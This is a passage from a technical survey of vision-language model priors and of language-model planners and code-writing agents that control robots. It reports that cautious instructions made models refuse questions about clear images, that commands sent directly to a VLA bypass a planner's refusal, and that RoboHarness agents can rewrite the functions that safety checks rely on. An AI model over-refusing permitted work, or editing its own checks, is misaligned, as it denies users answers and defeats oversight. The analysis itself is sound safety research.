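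Leng and colleagues reported gains of up to 7.4 points on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Later work casts doubt on the explanation. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) called such results highly misleading. When Chen and colleagues tested the method on POPE in *CONCOR*, the rate of correct "yes" answers rose from 74.4 to 76.6%, but the rate of false ones also rose, from 8.1 to 10.4%. The model had mostly become more likely to answer "yes", and overall accuracy barely changed, from 83.12 to 83.14%.

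Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, examined the internal workings of three contrastive methods. The size of the correction had no relation to whether the model was describing something absent, and a random disturbance of the same size worked at least as well. They attribute the gains in captioning to the rule that excludes unlikely tokens. On the test by Lan and colleagues, the original contrastive method lowered Qwen 3.5 27B's average score from 23.0 to 19.5%. Its counting score rose from 14 to 16%, but that is a difference of only two answers out of 100.

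Other versions may do better. Chen and colleagues tested one called AvisC, which alters the model's internal representation of the picture instead of adding noise. It raised correct "yes" answers and lowered false ones. Applying the correction selectively may also help. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) notes that the original method treats every question alike, but *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) describes a version that subtracts the prior only when it disagrees with the prediction made from the picture.

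### Prompts, attention and training

Alzahrani and colleagues tried four other remedies on their edited pictures, and none closed much of the gap:

| Remedy | What it requires | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that some pictures are altered | Two extra sentences in the prompt | 4.3 points |
| Reasoning before answering | Up to 16,384 tokens per question | 3.8 points (four models) |
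| Blurring all but the parts to be counted | Someone to mark those parts | 4.3 points |
| More attention to those parts inside the model | Marked parts and access to the network | 3.3 points (14 models, best of 12 settings for each) |

Even with the warning, the models averaged only 53.8%. The warning adds no new information, so the gain from it suggests that the models already had some visual evidence they were not using. Vo and colleagues got a larger gain, 21 points, by removing the backgrounds from their pictures, which also sometimes makes familiar subjects harder to recognise.

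The evidence on giving a model worked examples is mixed. Vo and colleagues found that showing models pictures of altered animals with the correct counts did not help, and some models generated text questioning whether the examples were valid. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports gains, mainly on pictures that contradict the prior. In the two models it examined, the examples shifted attention away from the parts of the picture that suggest the usual answer.

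Training can change more, but it has greater drawbacks. Vo and colleagues report that models trained specifically to count averaged only 36%, though this was about twice the score of the five leading models, and they gave the familiar answer less than half as often. That training needs labelled data for one skill. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, can damage other abilities. *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (2025) shows questions that a model answered correctly before such training and wrongly after it, and one case where the model switched into Japanese. The same paper shows contrastive decoding making correct answers wrong too. These are single examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

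For video, Kim and colleagues' counterfactual supervision needs little extra data and raised benchmark scores by 4.5 points on average. But it works only for changes where a program can derive the correct answer.

### When the expectation is the better guide

A prior is often right, and a model without one would do badly in fog. Bayes' rule shows why. For a picture $v$ of a dog,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{five}\mid v)}{P(\text{four}\mid v)} = \log\frac{P(v\mid\text{five})}{P(v\mid\text{four})} + \log\frac{P(\text{five})}{P(\text{four})}$$

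The first term on the right is the evidence from the picture and the second is the prior. The fitted formula of Vankadaru and DuTell has a similar additive form, though they did not test whether the models weigh the two parts optimally. If the picture is too blurred to show the legs, the first term is close to zero and the answer should depend on the prior, which will be right for nearly every real dog. By this standard, a model that falls back on "four" for a blurred dog is behaving sensibly, so the errors on clear pictures are signs of a fault but the blur results alone are not.

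Leng and colleagues themselves say priors are generally useful, and *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) warns that degrading the whole picture can erase helpful priors. Some questions require the prior. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) showed models a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are.

Weakening the prior everywhere therefore lowers accuracy when the prior is right. Vankadaru and DuTell tried an internal correction in three models on ordinary photographs. Accuracy rose by 2.9 to 13.6 points where the photograph contradicted the answer the model gave without seeing it, but fell by 2.9 to 11.8 points where the two agreed. Overall accuracy dropped slightly.

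The most likely answer may still be the wrong one for a robot to act on. If steam hides the inside of a mug, the best guess may be that the mug is empty, but turning it over could spill a drink. Vankadaru and DuTell suggest first asking the question without the picture, to measure the prior, and flagging cases where the prior is strong and the picture is poor. The system could then look again or decline to answer.

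### Abstaining from questions about clear pictures

Telling a model to decline to answer when it is unsure creates a different problem. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, gave three models the same pictures and questions twice, the second time with an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain, unsupported or not explicitly visible. They drew 2,000 questions each from VQAv2 (general questions), GQA (relations between objects) and POPE.

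| Model | Abstentions on VQAv2 | On GQA | On POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 → 32% | 0 → 28% | 0 → 56% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 0 → 13% | 0 → 3% | 0 → 4% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7 → 44% | 4 → 40% | 6 → 36% |

The instruction was about uncertainty, not harmful requests, and many of the pictures clearly showed what the question asked about. But the POPE figures may overstate the problem. Half of the standard POPE questions are about objects that are not in the picture, and Gupta and Chakraborty count "Not visible" as an abstention even though it is a reasonable answer to those questions.

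To find out whether the picture still mattered when a model abstained, they took the first token of its response and compared that token's logit with the clear picture and with a corrupted one:

$$V_l = z_l^{\text{clean}} - z_l^{\text{corrupt}}$$

They computed this difference at each layer $l$. It persisted when the models abstained, so the visual evidence was still affecting the output. They conclude that the models extract the answer from the picture but do not output it. The measurement alone does not establish this, because the first token of an abstention usually begins a phrase such as "I cannot determine", and the picture could affect that phrase even if the correct answer were not available to the model.

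The paired design gives better evidence, because each of these models had answered the same question without the cautious instruction. When Gupta and Chakraborty weakened the models' internal tendency to abstain, many correct answers returned, but wrong answers also increased in some tests, so some of the abstentions had been justified.

Without such an instruction, vision-language models commonly make the opposite mistake and abstain too little, according to *Lost in Contrast* (2026). Lan and colleagues asked six models questions that the picture could not answer, such as what was inside a closed box, and offered "unknown" as one of four options. The models chose "unknown" between 11% and 58% of the time.

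## Language models that plan for separately trained robot skills

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" A language model acting as the planner receives this request with a picture or description of the kitchen, and outputs a short command such as "find a sponge". A separate policy, trained on commands of this kind, then moves the robot. When the robot stops, the planner receives feedback, perhaps a new picture or a report that the sponge is in view, and outputs the next command. This repeats until the planner outputs "done".

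The planner can work without recordings of arm movements, and the policy doesn't need information about spills. But the planner's conclusions about the spill can affect the robot's movements only through the command it sends to the policy.

### Choosing a skill that is useful and possible

The design goes back to SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues introduced in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). A language model asked about a spill may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the kitchen has none. SayCan restricts the choice to a fixed list of skills, each with a short description, and uses the language model to compute the probability of each description as the next step of its reply. However, the model still has no information about whether a skill will work in this kitchen.

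The robot needs the probability that a skill will bring it closer to fulfilling the request. Let $I$ be the request, $s$ the current state of the kitchen and $\ell$ the description of a skill. The skill either succeeds or fails, so

$$P(\text{progress}\mid I,s,\ell) = P(\text{success}\mid s,\ell)\,P(\text{progress}\mid\text{success},I,\ell) + P(\text{failure}\mid s,\ell)\,P(\text{progress}\mid\text{failure},I,\ell)$$

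Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, which removes the second term. They also assume that a successful skill makes progress with probability $p(\ell\mid I)$, the language model's score for its description. SayCan therefore picks the skill with the highest product:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell \; p(\ell\mid I)\,P(\text{success}\mid s,\ell)$$

The chance of success comes from reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises a skill and receives a reward of 1 for succeeding and 0 for failing. Its average reward from a given state is then the probability $P$ of success, because $1\times P + 0\times(1-P) = P$. A network trained to predict this average gives "pick up the apple" a high value when an apple is in view and a low one in an empty corridor.

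With invented numbers for the spill, the calculation looks like this:

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success here | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the vacuum cleaner | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

The language model alone would choose the vacuum cleaner, but the product is more than five times as high for the sponge. The vacuum cleaner would score higher only if its chance of success rose above 0.53. Once the robot has found the sponge, SayCan adds that step to the text and scores the whole list again. In Ahn and colleagues' kitchen, the robot found a sponge, picked it up, brought it to the person and stopped.

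Ahn and colleagues tested 101 requests on a wheeled robot with one arm. In a mock kitchen, where they had also trained the skills, the plan was correct for 84% of requests and the robot carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%, so about a quarter of the correct plans failed in execution. Without the estimates of success, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. The drop was steepest, from 64% to 18%, on requests whose correct plan depended on the state of the robot and the scene, though there were only 11 of these. When they skipped the planner and gave each full request to a policy that accepts language, the policy completed none of the 101.

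The language model caused 65% of SayCan's errors. On long requests, it often stopped too early, such as after bringing one of two objects. It also handled negation poorly, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple, although generating an explanation before choosing a skill helped.

SayCan's rule for choosing skills has no term for harm. A skill that reliably pours bleach gets a high estimated chance of success whatever is already in the bowl, so only the language model's score can lower its ranking. The rule also ignores the harm a failed attempt can cause. For example, a robot that fails to pick up a full mug may knock it over.

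### From a list of skills to free commands

Ahn and colleagues had to define every skill in advance, and they proposed 551 of them. Newer systems often replace the list with a single VLA that accepts short instructions in ordinary language. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, count Hi Robot, π0.5 and Gemini Robotics 1.5 among these systems. In slightly simplified form, they describe them all with one formula:

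$$\pi(a_t\mid o_{\le t}, I) = \sum_{\ell} \pi_{\text{VLA}}(a_t\mid o_t,\ell)\;\pi_{\text{VLM}}(\ell\mid o_{\le t}, I)$$

The planner, $\pi_{\text{VLM}}$, turns the request $I$ and the observations so far into a command $\ell$. The VLA turns that command and the current observation $o_t$ into a movement $a_t$. The planner is no longer limited to a predefined list of commands, but the formula has no term like SayCan's estimate of whether the command will succeed.

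Google's robots follow this pattern. In an earlier version, a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gives an action model an instruction for each step (Google DeepMind, 2025). The July 2026 release pairs ER 2 with a VLA called Gemini Robotics 2 (Google DeepMind, 2026). ER 2 builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). Google says ER 2 can plan the next step while the robot is still moving, so the robot doesn't have to pause for planning.

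Hu and colleagues ran the same VLA in simulation with and without a planner to measure what the planner adds. Each figure below is an average over five tasks, with 200 trials per task. In the reasoning tasks, the instructions refer to objects indirectly, for example as the sourest fruit.

| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% |
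| VLA with a simple planner | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% |
| VLA with the best planner set-up | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% |

The best set-up used information from the simulator about which objects were touching, which a real robot would not have. A version without this information still did well on a real two-armed robot. Over five trials, it put 12 of 15 fruits on plates of the matching colour, compared with 9 for the simple planner and 3 for the VLA alone.

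Letting the planner reason before answering improved results in every comparison, but using a larger planner made little difference. Hu and colleagues suggest that current robot tests require no more knowledge than small models already have.

### Spoken coaching as training data

π0.7, a VLA that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, can take its commands from a person or from a planner called the high-level policy. This planner has the same architecture as the VLA. It receives the robot's observations, the overall task and the commands given so far, and outputs the next command.

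In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues used the two together to teach tasks for which they had collected no robot demonstrations. One was loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Given only that overall instruction, the robot completed part of the task after a few false starts, according to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person then talked it through the task with commands such as "open the air fryer with the left hand".

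The coaching sessions recorded what the robot observed and what the person told it to do next. Ai and colleagues fine-tuned the high-level policy on these records to produce the command a coach would have given. They needed no new recordings of arm movements. On five tasks, including toasting a bagel and scooping rice into a cooker, the robot made roughly as much progress with the fine-tuned high-level policy as with a live coach.

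The result suggests that the VLA could already make most of the movements but lacked the right sequence of commands. The method depends on a policy that can follow unfamiliar commands, since the older π0.5 and π0.6 performed very poorly under coaching. After a long search of π0.7's training data, Physical Intelligence also found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer and related recordings from an open dataset, so the appliance was not entirely new to the model. The progress score gives partial credit, with one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer, so matching the coach's score does not always mean finishing the task.

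### A coach that leaves after training

*CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model as the coach and fine-tuned the policy instead of a planner. The experiments used one WAM and one VLA in simulated kitchens. The two policies completed single steps in 79.2% and 86.2% of episodes but often stalled partway through longer tasks.

Tao and colleagues collected 500 states in which a policy had stalled and continued the same policy from each, with either the original instruction or the correct next step. For example, if the robot had stalled after putting a croissant in a pan, the next step was to turn on the burner. Naming the next step made the policy 4.6 times as likely to complete the next subgoal. Paraphrasing the original instruction made little difference, and naming the wrong step lowered success on the whole task, so the gain came from the instruction's content.

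The paper concludes that the policies stalled because they lacked the next step, not the skill. That seems right for some stalls but not for most. Giving the right command raised subgoal completion by 10.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 3% to about 13%. The large majority of runs still failed to complete the subgoal in the time allowed.

For the training stage, the coach watched the WAM and repeatedly chose the next step from a short list prepared for each task. Tao and colleagues kept the successful runs, replaced the coach's commands with the original instruction, and fine-tuned the WAM on these relabeled runs. They updated only the part that predicts video, not the part that produces movements. The table shows success on 18 long tasks in kitchens not used to collect the coached runs.

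| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 47.4% |
| Original policy, with the coach giving commands during the test | 41.9% |
| Fine-tuned on more human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuned on its own successes | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuned on successes coached from camera images | 56.8% |
| Fine-tuned on successes coached from simulator data | 59.3% |

Surprisingly, keeping the coach during the test lowered success. With the coach, the policy completed 28.7% of the episodes it had failed alone. Because total success still fell, the coached policy must have failed more than 40% of the episodes it had completed alone, although some of these outcomes would have changed by chance between runs. Tao and colleagues say the coach redirected episodes that were already going well.

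Hu and colleagues found instead that adding a planner greatly improved performance on long tasks. The policies' training may explain the difference. Tao and colleagues' policy had already been trained on long tasks with their overall instructions, whereas Hu and colleagues say that VLAs are trained mainly on short segments. If so, a planner helps most when the policy can't use the overall goal, and may interfere when it can.

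The fine-tuned policy runs without a vision-language model, which saves 43 queries per episode. It also runs without the intermediate commands, so a person can no longer read them to check the robot's plan.

### How commands and feedback go wrong

Ai and colleagues note that a command such as "open the fridge door" leaves out details such as how the arm should grasp the handle. They therefore give π0.7 a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, along with the command. This picture proved critical when they asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge after training it only on the reverse task.

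A planner can also lose detail before it writes anything. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a planner that received only the camera image completed 38.8% of long tasks. Adding a written description based on the object positions in that image raised this to 47.9%, and adding the simulator's contact information raised it to 52.4%. A description without positions did not help. The positions were already in the image, so the planner had been failing to use them.

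False reports of success cause a different failure. Suppose the gripper closes beside the sponge, but the system reports that the robot has picked it up. The planner moves on to "wipe the table", and the robot wipes with an empty gripper. Hu and colleagues simulated such errors by corrupting the component that judges success. An error rate of 10% did no harm, but at higher rates false reports of success sharply reduced performance. False reports of failure mattered less, because the next check usually corrected them. A real detector might repeat the same mistake at each check, so a robot could continue with a finished step for a long time.

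Judging progress remains hard for current models. Google reports that ER 2 assigns video frames to the correct one of five levels of task completion 57.4% of the time, more often than the rival models Google tested. ER 2 is much better at finding the moment of a particular event, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds, though a delay that long could make a robot overfill a cup when pouring coffee.

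The planner may also give a sensible command that the skill cannot carry out. Hu and colleagues reduced this problem by running the system ten times on a task and having a vision-language model summarise what the policy could do. With these summaries, success on long tasks rose from 52.4% to 60.0%. Summaries of the current attempt did not help in the same way.

Further training of the skill can make the mismatch worse. When Hu and colleagues used a smaller VLA fine-tuned on demonstrations from the test simulator, success on long tasks fell from 41.3% to 7.5%. They think the policy had become less responsive to small changes in wording. In a second test, they fine-tuned π0.5 on a single instruction, and success fell from 73.3% to 32.0%. A developer who improves a skill on its usual command may therefore make it less useful to a planner that words the command differently.

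### Asking a person when the next step is unclear

SayCan runs the highest-scoring skill even if another scores almost as high. If someone asks for "the mug" and there are two on the counter, it would be better for the robot to ask which one. KnowNo, from *Robots That Ask for Help* by Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), gives a planner a rule for when to ask.

The planner first lists several possible next steps and gives each a probability. The developers have already run it on a set of example scenes where they know the right step, and have chosen a threshold $\tau$ that the right step usually reaches, say in 90% of scenes. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold:

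$$C = \{\ell : p(\ell\mid I,s) \ge \tau\}$$

If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person. With a threshold of 0.2 and probabilities of 0.50 for the blue mug and 0.42 for the red one, both remain, so the robot asks. If the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.05, it would pick up the blue mug.

This method, called *conformal prediction*, does not require the planner's probabilities to be accurate. If the planner often gives the right step a low probability, the threshold must also be low, so more options remain and the robot asks more often. The 90% figure is an average over scenes that resemble the examples, and it may not hold in a kitchen that differs from them. It also covers only the choice of step, so the robot may correctly identify the mug the person wants and still drop it.

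Google has begun to test this ability together with refusal in ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark introduced with ER 2. According to The Robot Report, the benchmark measures whether a planner refuses unsafe calls to a robot's tools, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain.

### What a planner can and cannot do for safety

A person or a separate guard system can check a planner's readable commands before the robot moves, and the planner can also refuse a request. If a user asks it to mix bleach and vinegar, it can reply that the mixture is dangerous and send no command to the arm. But in SayCan's basic loop, the only alternative to running a skill is to output "done", so a designer has to add any option to object or ask a question.

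A planner may know about a danger and still fail to act on it. *IS-Bench* (2025) tested language models as planners for household tasks that contain hazards. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks, but only 33.8% safely. Prompting the models to reason about safety helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro then took 62.9% of the precautions needed before a risky step, up from 30.3%. But the prompting also lowered average task completion across the models by 9.4%. The models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current planners make such mistakes.

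In the formula for planner and VLA, the request $I$ appears only in the planner's part, so the VLA's movement depends only on the planner's command and the current observation. A better planner does not remove this limit. If the request was "make something to poison the dog" and the planner outputs "pour the bottle into the bowl", the VLA receives the same command as it would for making salad dressing. Anyone who can send commands directly to the VLA also bypasses any refusal by the planner.

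π0.7 is a partial exception, because its prompt can contain the overall task as well as the current step. That would let the policy distinguish pouring for a salad from pouring for some other stated task, if its training had taught it to. It still would not receive a purpose that the person left out of the request.

Checking each command separately can miss harm too. "Pick up the white bottle" and "pour it into the bowl" are both ordinary commands, and the danger comes from the vinegar already in the bowl. A guard would need information about the contents of both containers. The check would also depend on the skill doing what the command says, but the policies Jiang and colleagues tested usually reached for the familiar object instead of the one named.

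Timing is another limit. Hu and colleagues assumed that nothing else in the scene would move, and in many of their tests the VLA acted for eight seconds before the planner took control again. In a home, someone could put a hand under the robot's arm during those eight seconds. ER 2 processes continuous video, and Google reports that it stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which described this feature earlier, warns that it is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". ER 2's model card tells users not to rely on the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury.

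## Programs written by language models to control robots

A program can include conditions and limits that a planner's short command, such as "pick up the mug", leaves out. For instance, it can make the robot move slowly while holding the mug and stop if the mug drops out of view. Language models can write such programs, and a person can read one before the robot runs it. In *Practice Makes Precise*, an announcement from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Docca (2026) calls the approach "agentic robotics" and describes the code as interpretable, though this is more true of the program than of the functions it calls.

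### From a request to a running program

Developers give the model a list of functions, with a description of what each one takes and returns. Perception functions find things in the camera image, and movement functions control the arm. In *CaP-X* (2026), Fu, Yu and colleagues supply a function that outlines whatever object a phrase names, for example, and another that does *inverse kinematics*, which means working out the joint angles that bring the gripper to a chosen position. The model receives the list along with the request and writes a Python program that calls the functions. For "put the cup away from the edge", with invented functions, it might write:

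```
 1  cup = find("cup")
 2  edge = find_edge("table")
 3  if cup is None or edge is None:
 4      stop("cannot see the cup or the table edge")
 5  goal = free_spot(near=cup, away_from=edge, margin=0.20)
 6  set_speed_limit(0.25)     # metres per second
 7  grasp(cup)
 8  move_to(goal, keep_upright=True)
 9  release()
10  if distance(find("cup"), edge) < 0.20:
11      stop("the cup is still too close to the edge")
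```

Suppose the table is so crowded that `free_spot` finds no room and returns nothing. The program then fails at line 8, and Python prints an error because `move_to` has no target position. The model receives the error and writes a new program, perhaps one that clears some space first. In the test environment that Fu and colleagues built, nothing resets the scene between attempts, so the new program would start with the cup already in the gripper.

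Most of the models tested succeeded more often when they could read error messages and printed output from their programs. Adding camera images to this feedback made results worse than text alone, but results improved when a separate vision-language model described in words what had changed in the scene. The images may have hurt because models have had little training on code and pictures of physical tasks together.

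### Auditing the cup program

| Lines | What a check of the code can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Both functions are on the permitted list | Whether `find` returns the cup or, say, a bowl |
| 3–4 | The robot stops if either search returns nothing | What happens if a search returns the wrong thing |
| 5 | The program asks for a spot 20 cm from the edge, but doesn't handle the case where none exists | Whether the chosen spot is really empty |
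| 6 | The speed limit is 0.25 metres per second and comes before any movement | Whether the arm's controller obeys it |
| 7 | The robot grasps before it moves the cup | Where and how hard the gripper takes hold |
| 8 | The program asks for the cup to stay upright | Whether the cup slips |
| 9 | The robot lets go only after the move | Whether the cup is resting on the table |
| 10–11 | The robot looks again at the end | Whether `find` repeats an earlier mistake |

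The audit is useful even for a program this short because it reveals the fault in line 5 before the robot ends up holding a cup with nowhere to put it.

A *static checker*, which examines code without running it, can do much of this work automatically. It can reject a program that calls a function not on the list, sets a speed above the permitted maximum, specifies a fixed target inside a forbidden zone, or could call `release` before `move_to`. But the value of `goal` doesn't exist until the robot has looked at the table, so the checker can only confirm that the program will test the position before moving.

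The test has to happen while the robot runs. Seeed Studio's *Embodied Agent Architecture Design for reBot B601 RS Robotic Arm* describes a checker that runs 50 times a second, must approve each point on the arm's path, and aborts the movement at any violation. A gripper moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 5 millimetres between checks.

All these checks rely on what the perception functions return. If `find("cup")` returns the position of a bowl, the program can satisfy every rule while the robot moves the bowl. Line 10 may not catch the mistake, because it calls the same function.

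It is much easier to trace whether information is passed on and used in a program than in a VLA, because a reader can search the code for the variable instead of running an experiment. Nothing in the cup program records whether the cup is full, so the cup's contents can't affect what the program tells the arm to do. But a reader can't tell from the code whether a variable holds the right value.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Turing Machines*, measured how much perception errors affect a system called Code-Only-as-Policy, or COAP. They ran the same code in simulation with object positions measured from camera images and with the simulator's true positions. It succeeded in 63% of episodes with the measured positions and 83% with the true ones. The task's instructions to the robot were identical in both cases, so reading them would not have revealed the gap. In one failure, the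 system mistook a dartboard for a headset.

The programs' own checks helped, but they were incomplete. In episodes where something went wrong, COAP noticed the problem 76% of the time.

A function with a readable name can also run a neural network. *MobiAgent* (2026), which presents a competing system, notes that one robot in *CaP-X* has a grasp function that uses a learned network to propose gripper positions. It found that this robot navigated reliably but often failed to grasp. An audit of the program can show that it passes the object stored in `cup` to the network, but not which grasp the network will choose.

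### From prepared functions to coding agents

The approach goes back to Code as Policies, by Liang and colleagues, and ProgPrompt, by Singh and colleagues, both of which Fu and colleagues date to 2023. In these systems, functions that people had prepared carried out much of each task. One such function stacked a set of objects in a given order. According to *RoboRSI* (2026), ProgPrompt also put assertions into its programs, which are conditions that a program tests as it runs, much like line 3 of the cup program.

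When a language model's program calls functions written by people, it is hard to tell how much of the robot's success is due to the model and how much to those people. Fu and colleagues therefore compared 12 models with different function lists on seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to the other. The models did better when the functions handled more of each task.

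For comparison, seven of the researchers wrote programs with the same functions. After debugging, these programs succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. No model matched this on its first attempt with low-level functions. The comparison favoured the researchers because they could revise their programs before the test.

The researchers then built an agent, CaP-Agent0, that could make several attempts. It received written descriptions of changes in the scene and had nine helper functions taken from earlier successful programs. At each turn, it drafted several programs in parallel and combined them. It matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks, but this time the agent had the advantage, because the human programs ran only once. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher.

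Programs also responded better than VLAs to a changed instruction. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks, Fu and colleagues changed which object the instruction named. Across three groups of tasks, CaP-Agent0 succeeded 14 to 18% of the time, and the VLA π0.5 at most 1%. When they swapped the objects' positions instead, π0.5 did better than CaP-Agent0 in two of the three groups. CaP-Agent0's success rates were low throughout, so following the new instruction was often not enough to complete the task.

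Training can considerably improve the programs a small model writes. Fu and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters in simulation, rewarding programs that completed the task. On a real arm, the trained model's programs lifted a cube in 84% of 25 trials, up from 24% before training, and stacked cubes in 76%, up from 12%. They attribute the transfer to the functions the programs call, which were the same in simulation and on the real robot, so the model never had to learn to map pixels to joint movements.

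### Programs that run without a model

CaP-Agent0 calls language models while it works. COAP uses them only beforehand. Agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and tested a shared library of functions, plus a program for each task, without human involvement. The finished code then runs alone. At each step it computes

$$(x_{t+1}, a_t) = F_\theta(x_t, o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ contains the instruction, the camera images and the robot's joint readings, and $x_t$ is the program's record of the scene and its progress. The source code $\theta$ turns these into an updated record and the next stretch of movement, $a_t$. Because $\theta$ doesn't change during a task, the developers test the same code that will run, and the same record and observations always produce the same movement. Neither is guaranteed if a language model writes new code during the task.

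*Embodied Turing Machines* reports results on the RoboDojo benchmark. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced the benchmark in *RoboDojo*, with 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and 18 tasks for real robots. The figures below are success rates on the simulated tasks.

| System | All tasks | Memory tasks | Precision tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAP, code only | 70.2% | 89.9% | 75.1% | 56.4% |
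| PhysicalRSI, an agent with a VLA | 31.4% | 46.6% | 32.5% | 37.3% |
| Awomo-0.5, a WAM | 29.6% | 41.2% | 33.5% | 26.8% |
| Simate-beta, a VLA | 28.0% | 33.0% | 26.9% | 43.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5% | 38.7% | 4.0% | 8.2% |

COAP's lead on memory tasks makes sense. In one task, the robot covers three coloured cubes with cups and later has to uncover them in a set order. The program stores each cube's colour in a variable, so it doesn't matter that the cubes are out of sight.

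But COAP would do less well in a real kitchen than the comparison suggests. Its code contains the exact shapes of the robot and the objects, the camera settings and the height of the table, which the benchmark publishes. Nobody would supply these for an ordinary home. Each task also needs some task-specific code. On the tasks that test generalisation, the success rate fell from 77.3% in standard scenes to 54.1% with new objects, rooms and clutter. All the results come from simulation.

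A typical control step in the finished programs takes 0.3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and an episode needs at most 2.4% of the computation that a VLA would use. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) divides the work similarly on real robots. Coding agents write and improve the programs, which then handle fast control on their own because frequent model calls add delay. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that on real robots, unlike in simulation, the model could not easily raise its success rate by taking extra steps, because of safety constraints, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time.

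COAP needs a long development phase to achieve this speed. For tasks that had no program when the library was frozen, the agents needed up to 15 hours to reach an average success rate of 47%.

Code is less suited to dexterous tasks. It works well when a few numbers, such as the position and width of a cup, describe the situation, but cloth is harder to describe this way. In one failure, COAP's gripper closed on the hem of a shirt and the fabric slipped out, because the program had no good way to represent how the gripper was holding it. Errors in perception or contact accounted for 62% of the failures that the researchers analysed. Fu and colleagues, who favour code, acknowledge that VLAs have achieved impressive results on tasks such as folding shirts.

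### Calling a learned policy from code

One compromise is to use code for measuring and aligning and a learned policy for movements that are hard to program. The Chinese company SenseTime released SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B, a model that combines the two, in November 2026. According to ITBear's *商汤机器人操作视觉语言模型正式版发布 仿真评测成绩提升* (2026), it chooses during a task when to call a vision-language-action model and when to control the arm through code, and adjusts its approach as feedback comes in. In SenseTime's demonstrations, code turns the gripper to match an object's orientation and lowers a part in stages after lining it up with a hole.

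The model averaged 34.7 points on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, up from 10.0 for a preview version that relied mainly on a VLA. ITBear attributes much of the gain to switching between the two methods, but the versions may also differ in other ways. If 34.7 is the benchmark's progress score, it is higher than GPT-6 Astra's 29.0 but lower than PhysicalRSI's 36.3 and COAP's 75.5.

Docca says agents can similarly call GR00T 2, NVIDIA's WAM, to run skills in sequence and recover from errors.

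A call to a learned policy is much like a planner's command in that an auditor can see from the code which instruction the policy receives and when, but not which movements will follow. The code can still stop the policy after five seconds, for example, or measure the cup's position afterwards. A separate checker can keep enforcing the speed limit while the policy runs, because the check doesn't depend on where a movement came from.

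### When agents rewrite their own functions

The cup program is easy to audit partly because its functions stay the same. *RoboHarness* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets its agent read and edit the code behind every function and write replacements that command the joints directly. In one run, a tool returned an empty response, and the agent found the bug in a helper function, fixed it in one line and ran the tool again. In another, it used the supplied tools to grasp an object and then wrote its own joint-level script to lift it.

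They justify this by comparing what the robot can reach. Let $\mathcal{M}(h)$ be the movements available through a fixed set of tools $h$, and $\mathcal{M}(e)$ all the movements that the robot's joints allow. Then

$$\mathcal{M}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{M}(e)$$

so an agent limited to the tools can never do better than one that controls the joints, and may do worse. Tools, they argue, should be "a ladder, not a fence". The same formula is a reason for caution, because the movements that a fixed list rules out include harmful ones. A rule that permits only listed functions means little if the agent can change what `move_to` does.

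A developer could place the checker below the joint commands, where the agent can't edit it. The checker could still enforce speed limits and forbidden zones, but joint commands don't identify objects such as cups, so it would need its own perception system to enforce a rule such as "never tip a full cup". Rules about objects are easiest to write at the level of named functions, which this kind of agent can bypass. Most systems don't yet let the agent edit or create its own tools. Of the 11 others that Qu and colleagues compared, three do, all with some conditions.

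Program length is a problem even when the functions are fixed. The cup program has two decisions and three ways to end, but a program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions can have $2^{20}$, or about a million, routes through it. A short program can also run many operations. In COAP, a single call to transfer an object sets off about ten, from generating possible grasps to confirming the final position.

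Sharing code reduces the work of reviewing it. About 83% of the code that a new COAP task runs comes from the library, so someone who had already reviewed the library would only have to read the rest. Sharing code can also simplify corrections. When bowls held by the rim kept slipping during fast movements, adding one line to limit the speed for that kind of grasp stopped the drops. Retraining a VLA to fix the problem would be much less direct.

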